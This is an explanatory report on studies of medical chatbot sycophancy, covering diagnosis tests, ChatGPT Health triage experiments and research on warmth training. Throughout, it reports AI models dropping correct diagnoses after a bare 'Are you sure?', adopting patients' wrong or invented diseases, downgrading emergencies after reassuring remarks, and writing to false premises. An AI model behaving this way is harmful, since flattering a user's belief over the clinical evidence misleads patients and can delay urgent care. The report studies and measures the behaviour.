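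The researchers varied how far the patient's belief was from the truth. It could be the correct diagnosis, a close distractor (one of the wrong options from the original question), a real but unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". A model that checks the belief against the symptoms should reject an invented disease much more readily than a close distractor.

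They also varied how the patient argues. Four personas name a condition:

- an anxious patient who has spent the night reading health forums
- a patient who can't face the model's diagnosis and wants a less frightening one
- a patient who reports that another AI system disagrees
- a patient who has seen many doctors, feels dismissed and claims to have a rare disease

Two control personas name no condition. One accepts the diagnosis and asks practical questions, which shows how much the ranking drifts without pushback. The other only expresses doubt ("Are you sure?").

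The test covered nine models, with five runs of each conversation. Seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were the free models in the two most widely used chat assistants.

The simulated patients don't talk like real ones. In one case, a glass worker reports "interstitial fibrosis with reticulonodular infiltrate" on his own chest X-ray. The models therefore started with much better information than a chatbot usually gets.

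### How often the models gave in

After the patient objected three times, the chatbots ranked the patient's wrong diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations on average, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was a close distractor. With close distractors, Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%.

Six of the seven open-weight models also adopted invented diseases, and four of them did so more often than they adopted a real but unrelated disease. Google's Gemma-3-27B adopted the invented disease in 50.0% of conversations, compared with 2.8% for Luna and none for Sonnet. Invented diseases may be harder to reject because, unlike real diseases, they have no known symptoms to check against the case.

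One example is the glass worker, who has silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. Gemma ranked silicosis first, with the highest confidence rating. The patient objected that silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether it could be "Vorliera syndrome" instead. After this one objection, Gemma replaced silicosis in first place with "Vorliera Syndrome (Hypersensitivity Pneumonitis)", attaching a real lung disease to the invented name. Manoranjan and colleagues count such answers as adoption. Without them, Gemma's adoption rate for invented diseases on the MedQA cases would be 17.8 points lower.

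Models adopted the wrong belief in 43.0% of conversations with the patient claiming a rare disease, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three personas. But this result is the hardest to call sycophancy. Although this patient is instructed not to add symptoms or medical history beyond the case, the role includes a long illness that many doctors dismissed, which is a kind of medical history. It gives a model some reason to doubt a common diagnosis, but not to accept an invented one.

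The next table shows how three objections in favour of a close distractor affected the models' accuracy on the MedQA cases. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Correct diagnoses kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3 | 48.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 | 43.5 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.8 | 33.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.4 | 31.3 | 70.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 46.4 | 29.4 | 60.3 |
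| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.8 | 25.1 | 49.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.9 | 8.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9 | 6.9 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40.2 | 8.1 | 17.7 |

For every model except Gemma, at least 70% of the changes in leading diagnosis came right after the patient's first objection.

### Doubt without an alternative

Chatbots changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations when the patient expressed doubt without naming a disease. Only the persona claiming a rare disease led to more changes. When the patient accepted the diagnosis and asked practical questions, chatbots changed it in about 16% of conversations. Even Sonnet changed its leading diagnosis in 48.4% of conversations after doubt alone, compared with 7.8% after practical questions.

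It seems odd that "Are you sure?" should sway a model more than an argument for a particular disease. Part of the explanation may be that a model can accommodate a named disease by adding it lower down its list of possible diagnoses, but can accommodate bare doubt only by reordering the list.

Counting only the conversations in which a chatbot adopts the patient's self-diagnosis leaves out much of the damage. Across the personas that named a condition, the model changed its leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations, and in nearly half of those it moved to a third diagnosis that the patient hadn't suggested. If the traveller insists on a pulled muscle and the chatbot switches from a clot to pneumonia, it has dropped the correct diagnosis without adopting the traveller's.

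Some of these changes have nothing to do with the patient's objections. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0% of conversations about invented diseases, but also in 20.2% of conversations in which the patient only asked practical questions. With close distractors, Luna changed its diagnosis more often than Sonnet (41.5% against 29.5%). Subtracting each model's rate of change in the practical-question conversations leaves 21.2 points for Luna and 21.6 for Sonnet. On this measure, Luna is no more easily swayed than Sonnet, although its diagnoses are less stable in general.

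The models were less likely to give up a diagnosis when they were more certain of it, but they still gave up many of these. They rated their confidence in nearly every leading diagnosis at 4 or 5 out of 5, so Manoranjan and colleagues also estimated certainty from the probabilities that six open-weight models assigned to each diagnosis. When the user expressed doubt without giving a reason, these six models gave up 75.3% of the diagnoses they were least certain of and 46.0% of those they were most certain of. It makes sense that they gave up the less certain diagnoses more often, but they should have kept far more of the ones they were most certain of.

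### When the patient is right

The conversations in which the patient named the correct disease help to distinguish firmness from stubbornness.

In these conversations, Sonnet moved from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one in 6.7% of the MedQA cases, the lowest rate of the nine models, while Llama-3.1-8B had the highest, at 51.9%. Part of the gap exists because Sonnet had fewer wrong diagnoses to correct. But even among conversations that began with a wrong diagnosis, Sonnet ended with the correct one in about 17% and Llama in about 73%.

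When Sonnet was wrong and the patient was right, Sonnet usually failed to adopt the correct diagnosis, even after three attempts. Its true performance may be somewhat better, because the scoring can mark an acceptable first diagnosis as wrong if it is less specific than the official answer. Still, Shapira and colleagues saw a similar reluctance to change in Claude Opus 5 on factual questions, and this reluctance makes a low adoption rate less impressive.

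Llama's 73% isn't a good sign either, because it adopted correct beliefs only 4.9 percentage points more often than close wrong ones. It was mostly following the patient. For Gemma the difference was 1.4 points. Every model except Mistral-7B adopted correct beliefs more often than any kind of wrong one, which suggests that the symptoms had some effect on most models' answers.

In these conversations, when Sonnet's first diagnosis was correct and the patient proposed that same disease, Sonnet kept it only 75.0% of the time, less often than when the patient proposed a close distractor. This result is probably an artefact. Manoranjan and colleagues suspect that some personas argued against the model's diagnosis even when it matched their own. The frightened patient, for example, is told to reject the leading diagnosis whatever it is.

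Few other tests include patients who are right. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that give in to a wrong belief from those that rightly accept a correction. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that many models with strong diagnostic ability abandon correct diagnoses under pressure. It separately tests whether models change their diagnosis when they should.

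### Other tests of pushback

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 897 published case reports. After the model gave its diagnosis, a simulated user objected four times, starting with mild confusion and ending with open distrust of the AI. The researchers measured Resistance, which is calculated after each objection:

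Resistance after objection t = cases with no reversal so far ÷ all cases

After four objections, Resistance was 94.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83.3% for GPT-5, 16.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two Claude models had reversed more than half of their diagnoses after the first and mildest objection.

This puts Claude last, whereas the newer Claude Sonnet 5 kept the most correct diagnoses in the graded-belief test. The models may have improved, but the comparison was also uneven. Kim and colleagues ran the Claude models without extended thinking, which lets them reason before answering, and capped their replies at 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words. The other companies' models ran on their default settings. OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote the objections and judged the reversals, was also one of the ten models tested. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge instead, every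 model's Resistance fell less, but the companies ranked in the same order.

Reversing a wrong diagnosis also lowers Resistance, so high Resistance isn't always good. Some objections also contained a fair point. In one, the user correctly observed that the tumour Gemini had diagnosed mostly affects younger people.

Kim and colleagues distinguished right answers from wrong ones only in a second set of 1,000 questions about research abstracts, which the models answered with yes, no or maybe. By the fourth objection, GPT-5 had reversed 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. The researchers conclude that models defend their wrong answers more confidently. But they also noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it. That could explain the difference if "maybe" is seldom the right answer, because the answers they kept would then be mostly wrong.

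Other researchers have tested advice and medical facts instead of diagnoses. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 conversations in which a user wants the model to endorse an unsafe belief, such as one about taking two medicines that both contain paracetamol or putting off care for warning signs. Across 20 models, 5.9% of first answers supported the belief. This rose to 58.5% after the user cited personal experience and 75.7% by the fifth message. Models did worst when the user was resisting advice to seek care, which is the most dangerous failure for a self-diagnosis because it leads to under-triage.

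Hazare, Goel and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*. They challenged five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 200 vignettes, each with an agreed correct treatment. Overall, 7.1% of responses were sycophantic, ranging from 2.4% to 15.3% across models.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, asked five open-weight models 500 questions about medical facts. When a user disputed a correct answer, the models switched to the user's false claim in 6.99% of trials. When the same claim was in the first message, they endorsed it in 2.53%. Fanous and colleagues had found that three commercial models gave in more often when the claim came first, so it isn't settled whether a false claim is more dangerous in the first message or as a later objection.

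Ping and colleagues also found that the models gave in most often to objections without evidence (8.69% of the time, compared with 5.67% for objections that cited several invented sources). Bare doubt had a similar effect in the graded-belief test. A self-diagnosing user may therefore be able to change a chatbot's answer without giving any argument.

### Why the rates can't be compared

All these studies found that models abandon sound answers even when given no new medical facts. Their headline rates range from about 7% to 87%, mainly because the studies count different things.

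| Study | What the user disputes | What counts as giving in | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoranjan and colleagues | A diagnosis, right or wrong | The patient's wrong diagnosis leads the list after three objections | 23.2% of conversations |
| Kim and colleagues | A diagnosis, right or wrong | Any reversal within four objections | 5.8% to 95.3% of cases, depending on the model |
| Joy and Farhan | Advice against an unsafe belief | Any support for the belief in any of five answers | 86.8% of conversations |
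| Hazare and colleagues | Correct treatment advice | A sycophantic response to the challenge | 7.1% of responses |
| Ping and colleagues | A correct answer to a factual question | A switch to the user's claim after one objection | 6.99% of trials |

Joy and Farhan's rate is high partly because a conversation counts as a failure if even one of its five answers supports the unsafe belief, and because an answer that warns the user but still helps them go ahead counts as support. The rate for individual answers is 50.5%. Most of the models they tested were also fairly small. The best of them, GPT-5.4-Mini, supported the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its answers and did so at least once in half of its conversations.

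Ping and colleagues found that the rate varied more between questions than between models. It was 16.6% for questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, and between 1.8% and 5.5% for every other category.

Different measures can give very different rates, even for the same set of conversations. With close distractors, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the patient's belief in 15.7% of conversations and changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. On the MedQA cases, it gave up 30.0% of its correct diagnoses. The last figure is the most direct answer to this section's question, but few of the studies report an equivalent for diagnosis.

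### Medical training, size and reasoning

Extra training on medical material seems to help. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma-3-27B with such training, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about close distractors, compared with 79.2% for Gemma. It still adopted invented diseases in 26.2% of conversations. Joy and Farhan tested the same pair and found that MedGemma supported unsafe beliefs in 47.6% of answers, compared with 61.4% for Gemma. In a smaller pair, the medical version lowered this rate from 67.9% to 46.2%, but clearly safe answers rose only from 16.4% to 20.2%, because vague answers replaced most of the unsafe ones that disappeared. All this evidence comes from one family of models, so it may not hold for others.

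The evidence on model size is weaker than it first looks. Manoranjan and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The larger model changed its diagnosis in 65.2% of conversations about close distractors, compared with 80.2% for the smaller model. Both lost about 22 percentage points of accuracy, but the smaller model had far fewer correct diagnoses to lose.

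However, the two models also belong to different releases. Joy and Farhan also tested Llama-3.1-70B, which helps separate the effect of size from that of release. Within release 3.1, increasing the size from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced unsafe answers only from 43.0% to 41.9%, whereas moving to release 3.3 at the same size reduced them to 34.7%. Much of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from better training. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) did find that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families resisted user pressure better. But family can matter more than size, since Qwen3.5-9B changed its diagnosis far less often than Llama-3.3-70B.

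Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made the results worse. In Kim and colleagues' test, OpenAI's reasoning models kept 83% to 85% of their diagnoses after four objections, compared with 39% to 49% for its other models. When Joy and Farhan ran four models with more reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer for 1.8 more messages on average, two others improved by less than half a message, and Phi-4-Mini changed its answer slightly sooner, though its reasoning version is a separately trained model.

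Reasoning can also lead a model to agree with a user who is wrong. Christophe and colleagues found that reasoning models often justify a wrong suggestion when the user claims authority. Ping and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two models that had the correct answer in their instructions. When the models devoted more than 40% of their reasoning to re-examining their earlier answer instead of the medical question, they gave in about 77% of the time, compared with less than 2% when they did little of this. The re-examination may have caused the models to give in, or it may have been a sign that they were already about to.

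## Do the test results hold for real products and real users?

Most of the tests described so far sent questions straight to a language model. Companies that sell chatbots add their own instructions and sometimes features such as access to medical records, and any of these can change the answer. Real users also differ from simulated patients, who usually know every relevant fact and report it in good order. The closest test of a real product used ChatGPT Health. Another person's unsupported opinion changed its advice in some borderline cases, but seldom moved it outside the range that doctors accepted.

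### A friend's opinion and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how well it triages, through the same web page the public uses (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood test results and vital signs.

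For each of these 60 vignettes, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had already judged which level was right. They accepted only one level in half the vignettes and considered two neighbouring levels reasonable in the rest, which were the borderline cases.

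The researchers tested 16 variants of each vignette, for 960 responses in total. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and whether the patient repeated an unfounded opinion about the symptoms, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." The abstract describes these remarks as friends or family playing the symptoms down, but according to the methods section, some were false alarms.

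Such a remark from a friend resembles a self-diagnosis in that it comes early and adds no clinical facts, but it names no disease and isn't the patient's own opinion. A chatbot has even less reason to change its advice for a friend's opinion than for the patient's.

In borderline cases, the chatbot's recommendation differed from its baseline answer in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without a remark and 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect.

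### Why the odds ratio misleads

Ramaswamy and colleagues report this result as an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026), a briefing for the health industry, says the chatbot was almost 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms, which misstates both the size and the direction of the effect.

Shifts were four times as common with a remark, not twelve. Even the ordinary odds ratio, calculated from the totals, is only about 4.5:

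(32 ÷ 208) ÷ (8 ÷ 232) ≈ 4.5

The figure of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within a single vignette, which can differ greatly from the average across vignettes. Suppose that in one vignette out of six the chatbot is close to undecided, and a remark raises the chance of a shift from 20% to 75%. The odds rise from 0.25 to 3, an odds ratio of 12. If the answer never changes in the other five vignettes, the average chance of a shift across all six rises from 3.3% to 12.5%, which is close to what the researchers observed.

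An odds ratio near 12 can correctly describe how strongly a remark influences an answer that could go either way, but it is a poor measure of how often the advice changes, which rose by ten percentage points.

The 40 shifts also went in both directions, 21 towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Eight of the 40 occurred without any remark, so between 13 and 21 of the 240 responses with a remark (about 5% to 9%) shifted towards less urgent care. Some of the shifts towards more urgent care may have followed remarks that raised a false alarm. If so, the chatbot was adopting whichever opinion the remark expressed, and counting only the shifts towards less urgent care would understate the problem.

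Most of the shifts were small, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. Ramaswamy and colleagues list these ranges in their supplement. In 24 of the 30 borderline vignettes, the range ran from seeing a doctor within 48 hours to going to the emergency department. One of these vignettes described a swollen calf after long-haul travel, which could be a clot in the leg. If the air traveller had this symptom and added that a friend thought it was nothing, the chatbot might switch from recommending the emergency department to recommending a doctor's appointment in the next two days, and the doctors would accept either answer.

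That makes the shift less dangerous, but the reasoning is still unsound, because the friend's remark contained no information about the leg. The practical harm depends on what the traveller does next, since someone who has two days to arrange an appointment can more easily decide not to make one.

### Did the remarks affect clear cases?

The remarks did not increase under-triage in cases where the doctors accepted only one triage level and the patient needed to be seen within 48 hours. The chatbot under-triaged the patient in 20 of 112 responses without a remark and 15 of 112 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

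Ramaswamy and colleagues explain this in their replies to the journal's reviewers, published as a *Peer Review File*. They argue that an outside opinion can decide between two defensible answers but has less influence when the clinical signs are strong. That's plausible, and it fits the finding that models gave up their least certain diagnoses most readily when a patient objected, but this test can offer little evidence for it.

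Of the 35 under-triaged responses, 28 came from one scenario, a worsening asthma attack, and 5 came from another. The chatbot got the asthma attack wrong most of the time (28 of 32 responses) whether or not the patient mentioned a friend, so a reassuring remark could hardly have raised the error rate. Errors were rare in the other urgent scenarios, so the test had little chance of detecting a modest effect.

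The asthma responses also show that a chatbot can discount a warning sign even when the user offers no opinion. In one version, the patient's blood carbon dioxide had begun to rise, a sign of failing breathing. ChatGPT Health identified the rise but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It did so even in versions where nobody had offered an opinion, so anchoring on a suggested diagnosis can't explain those responses.

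The second scenario was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. Across the two scenarios, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), which became the study's best-known result. When the researchers later added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. One of the journal's reviewers remarked that the combined results looked better than the paper had first suggested. The combined under-triage rate is 17% (33 of 192). Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses emergencies in use, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers chose.

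The same reviewer objected that the figure of 960 responses overstated how much was tested. If changing the patient's race or insurance barely affects the answer, the study is closer to 60 cases, each tested 16 times.

The chatbot was too cautious about harmless problems. When it was given only the symptoms, it recommended a doctor's visit in 61 of 64 responses. When it also had test results and examination findings, this fell to 22 of 64. It never sent these patients to the emergency department. Most people at home have no such results to enter, so someone with a harmless complaint would probably be told to see a doctor unnecessarily, with or without a self-diagnosis.

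### The dispute over the format

The instructions in this test were unlike anything a patient would write. They required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, pick one letter from A to D, and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much these rules affected the results. The first version, from March 2026, attributed triage failures to the format rather than the models. It used 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a doctor's direction. Five models chose the right level of urgency in 63.6% of responses under the exam rules and 70.1% when they answered ordinary patient-style messages freely.

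The most striking result came from one asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times per model in each format. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

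The current version of the paper adds a second experiment, which used the 60 original vignettes and six models. A second doctor checked that the patient-style rewrites kept the same facts and urgency. This time the free answers did slightly worse than the exam format, which undercuts the simple conclusion. The table gives the percentage of all responses within the accepted range, and the percentage of responses that under-triaged the four emergency vignettes (two versions each of asthma and ketoacidosis).

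| Message and answer format | Within accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, all the exam rules | 81.8 | 17 |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7 | 50 |
| Patient-style message, one letter | 84.4 | 21 |

In a fourth condition, the researchers kept the original wording and removed only the rules about how to answer. Accuracy hardly changed.

Much of the 50% in the table depends on how the answers were scored. In every one of those free answers, the model had told the patient to be seen the same day. The scale has nothing between "within 24–48 hours" and "now", and the two models that scored the answers put "today" in the less urgent category. About 60% of the free answers also depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. In a real conversation, the patient could reply with the reading and get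 more definite advice.

The standard was also debatable. The doctor who audited a small sample of difficult answers rated 20 of 23 as safe. The doctor's preferred level of urgency fell within the original study's accepted range for only six of 15 contested answers.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues have accordingly narrowed their claim. Format changes the measured error rate, sometimes from 0% to 100% for a single case, but not in a consistent direction. Letting models talk normally may improve their advice, make it worse, or only make it harder to score. The 52% figure is therefore weak evidence about emergency triage in general, but the experiments don't show that ChatGPT Health was safe either.

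The ban on questions is the most serious defect in a test of self-diagnosis. The chatbot couldn't ask why the friend thought the symptoms were minor, or whether the friend had noticed that the patient was struggling to breathe. Letting the chatbot respond freely to a single message doesn't solve this, because nobody answers its questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with several turns and scripted patient answers, which they consider the most important missing experiment in this area.

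### A reassuring remark in a clear emergency

One part of the first experiment is directly relevant to early suggestions. The researchers ran all 16 variants of the original symptom-only prompts for asthma and for ketoacidosis on two models. Half of the variants included somebody's mistaken opinion. These opinions must have been falsely reassuring, because an alarming one would have been correct in an emergency.

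GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every response. Claude Opus 4.6 did so as follows:

| Emergency | No remark | With a remark |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The difference for asthma could easily be chance, but the one for ketoacidosis probably isn't. If the remark made no difference and the responses were independent, a gap that large would appear in about one in 700 experiments.

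This is a small result from one model and one patient, but it weakens the idea that an outside opinion matters only in borderline cases. The doctors who set the standard regarded ketoacidosis as an unambiguous emergency, and Opus recognised it as one every time until somebody played it down. In contrast, ChatGPT Health, the product that Ramaswamy and colleagues criticised, sent the same patient, described by symptoms alone, to the emergency department in all 16 variants, including the eight with a remark.

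Ranking the two on this basis would be a mistake. With test results added, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the same ketoacidosis patient in 5 of 16 responses. The published averages combine resistance to suggestion with skill at triage, which are separate abilities.

### From a model to a product

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. In a side experiment that shows why this matters, they put an instruction before the patient-style messages, telling the model to act as an experienced clinician doing remote triage and to keep a problem's seriousness separate from its urgency.

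GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy was 90.0% with this instruction and 74.2% when it answered the same messages freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 66.7% with the instruction and 80.8% without it. Part of the difference may again come from the format, because the instruction also made the models choose from four categories. Still, users of a finished product would never see such an instruction, and accuracy was much higher with it for one model and much lower for the other. A model's test results are therefore an uncertain guide to how a chatbot built on it will perform.

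OpenAI said the ChatGPT Health study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company continuously updates the model, according to Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners. The first point is fair, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues make it in more detail. The second is true but is only limited reassurance, because an update can introduce a fault as well as remove one, and someone has to repeat the test to find out.

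Newer models have since overtaken the small version of GPT-5 behind ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three later models on respiratory scenarios, with 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In the 50 responses per model that involved high-risk problems, they under-triaged 4, 8 and 11 times, respectively.

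These rates are far lower than ChatGPT Health's 28 out of 32 for the asthma attack. The scenarios were different, so the gap doesn't measure progress, but near-total failure on a serious breathing problem no longer looks typical. The figures also come from ordinary triage, so they don't show whether the same models would give the same advice if the patient had said it was just a cold.

OpenAI has a health test, HealthBench, which covers emergency referrals. Ramaswamy and colleagues write in the peer review file that 262 doctors supplied types of situation, that OpenAI turned these into 5,000 conversations, and that it scores the chatbot's replies against detailed criteria. Replying in a conversation is closer to ordinary use than picking a lettered answer. However, a good score for emergency referrals would show only that the chatbot recognises emergencies, not that its advice stays the same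 when the user proposes a diagnosis.

### What real users change

Small effects matter more when a product has many users. More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, according to OpenAI figures reported by Advisory Board. If one in a hundred of them described a borderline problem and passed on someone's mistaken opinion about it, a ten-point rise in shifts would change the advice for about 40,000 people a day. Most of those changes would stay within the range doctors accept.

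The one-in-a-hundred figure is only an illustration. Wang and colleagues estimate that 13 of 100 real questions contained a false premise, but this is a rough guide at best because it covers false premises of every kind. The share of health messages that contain a self-diagnosis also isn't enough by itself, because it can include people who ask whether a mole looks like melanoma as well as people who are already sure it does.

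Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the chatbot would do worse with real users than with their vignettes. Patients leave things out, and a chatbot that misses emergencies when the description is clear is unlikely to do better when it is muddled. In their replies to the reviewers, they say more cautiously that the size and even the direction of the difference would need testing.

The trial by Bean and colleagues supports the pessimistic view, since people using the chatbots identified far fewer conditions than the same chatbots did when given the full scenario. Both the users and the models contributed to the poor results. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, who directs a diagnosis research centre at the University of California, San Francisco, says the chatbots sometimes focused on a single term and gave inconsistent answers to similar symptoms.

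A chatbot that fixes on one term could be especially vulnerable to a self-diagnosis, because a diagnosis such as "pulled muscle" is likely to be more specific than anything else in the message, including symptoms such as "chest pain". The trial didn't test this, because the researchers gave participants their symptoms. Nobody was defending a theory about their own body or leaving out facts that didn't fit it.

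But missing information doesn't always make the advice more dangerous. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' first experiment, the researchers wrote a full and a very short patient-style message about the asthma attack. Under the exam rules, the five models recommended emergency care in all 25 responses to the short message but in only 12 of 25 responses to the fuller one. The extra detail may have made the attack seem less serious. Across all 17 scenarios, though, responses to the short messages were correct less often (61.2%, compared with 66.1% for the fuller ones).

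This makes it hard to predict how well a chatbot would do with a self-diagnosing user. If the user's theory leads them to leave out a detail that suggests a different diagnosis, the chatbot will do worse unless it asks about it. It may also do worse if the theory leads them to add reassuring details ("it only hurts because I lifted a suitcase"), even though it then has more information.

Users can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one by the chatbot's stated confidence. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79.3% for correct triage and 76.1% for incorrect triage. Once Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for how hard each vignette was, confidence no longer predicted whether an answer was right.

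### Joe Riley's leukaemia

Joe Riley, a 75-year-old retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells that often progresses slowly. He had told his family that treatment wasn't urgent, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Relying on your doctor or AI miracle cure, death and debilitation?* (2026).

His son Ben learned otherwise in the summer of 2025. According to The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, Ben looked through his father's online medical record in Texas and found a note about the window for treatment. Joe had accounts with many AI tools and often used them to research his cancer. While Ben was deciding what to do, a new message appeared in the record. Joe had sent his oncologist some of this research, apparently to justify refusing treatment.

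The case shows how much can depend on a patient's private research. It differs from the experiments in an important way because Riley already had a correct diagnosis from his doctors, and his dangerous belief was that he should not have the treatment they recommended. In Joy and Farhan's test, models also did worst when a simulated user resisted advice to seek care.

Whether a chatbot adopted Riley's belief depends on who raised it first. If Riley proposed a mistaken idea about his illness and a chatbot built its answers around it, the chatbot made the same kind of error as agreeing that the air traveller has pulled a muscle. If a chatbot introduced the idea and Riley accepted it, the error began with the chatbot's medical information, and making the chatbot less agreeable would not have prevented it. To tell which happened, one would need to check the early messages, because later ones could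 look the same in both cases.

A person who uses several chatbots can get an idea from one and present it to the next as their own view. The second chatbot would then be adopting a belief that the user holds sincerely but that came from the first.

It's also hard to know what Riley would have done without AI. Genetic Literacy Project says he bristled when people questioned his intellectual judgement, so he might have found reasons to refuse treatment in medical journals instead. A chatbot could still have made it easier for him to keep refusing by answering each new doubt with something that looked like research. To judge that, we would need to know what he asked, what the chatbots replied, and whether any of them told him plainly that he could lose the chance of treatment by waiting.

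## Is the chatbots' error the same as the doctors' error?

The errors are only partly the same. Doctors and chatbots both tend to stop looking for other diagnoses too early, and the way a case is first presented influences both. But a doctor who has anchored on a diagnosis keeps it for too long, whereas a chatbot often drops its own correct diagnosis as soon as the user doubts it. This difference matters for prevention because asking an anchored doctor to think again may help, but the same request can make a chatbot abandon a correct diagnosis.

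The final diagnosis seldom shows which mechanism caused an error, as Martínez and Martínez point out for doctors. Researchers can tell the mechanisms apart by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, because each mechanism should produce different results.

| Change to the conversation | If the cause is anchoring | If the cause is premature closure | If the cause is sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
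| The same facts arrive in a different order | The diagnosis changes | The diagnosis changes if the model answers before the decisive fact | The diagnosis stays the same |
| The user doubts the diagnosis but names no other | The model keeps its diagnosis | The model keeps its diagnosis | The model drops its diagnosis |
| The opinion comes from a stranger instead of the user | The effect is the same | The effect is the same | The effect is weaker |

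### Training that rewards agreement

Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, which makes the kinds of answer that raters prefer more likely. A rater who can't check whether an answer is medically correct has to go by how helpful it seems, and *Helpful, harmless, honest?* explains that an answer seems more helpful when it assumes the user is right. Suppose raters compare two replies to the air traveller with chest pain. One agrees that it sounds like a pulled muscle and explains how to rest it, and the other says that only an examination can rule out a clot. If raters choose the first reply slightly too often, the training will favour agreement, even though nobody intended that.

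*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants on four tasks, and concluded that it probably comes from how companies train these models.

Training a model to sound friendly can have a similar effect without any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning, then trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies. The warm models' error rate on medical exam questions was 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models' rate.

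Across all four sets of questions, the gap was 6.8 points for plain questions and 12.1 points when the user added a wrong belief and an emotional remark. More than half of the larger gap was present even when the user stated no belief, so warmth training made the models less accurate in general as well as more agreeable.

The retraining itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because three of the models did about as well as before, or better, after training on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The warm models also mostly kept their knowledge, and only the smallest did noticeably worse on a broad multiple-choice test. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other, and that models learn both habits together. Raters may instead have rewarded warmth over correctness in the models' earlier training. The experiment doesn't show which explanation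 is right.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, show more directly that a model can go along with a false assumption even when it has the knowledge to reject it. They asked five models to write about supposed differences between two names for the same drug. A patient might make a similar request by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The same models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly in earlier work, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests.

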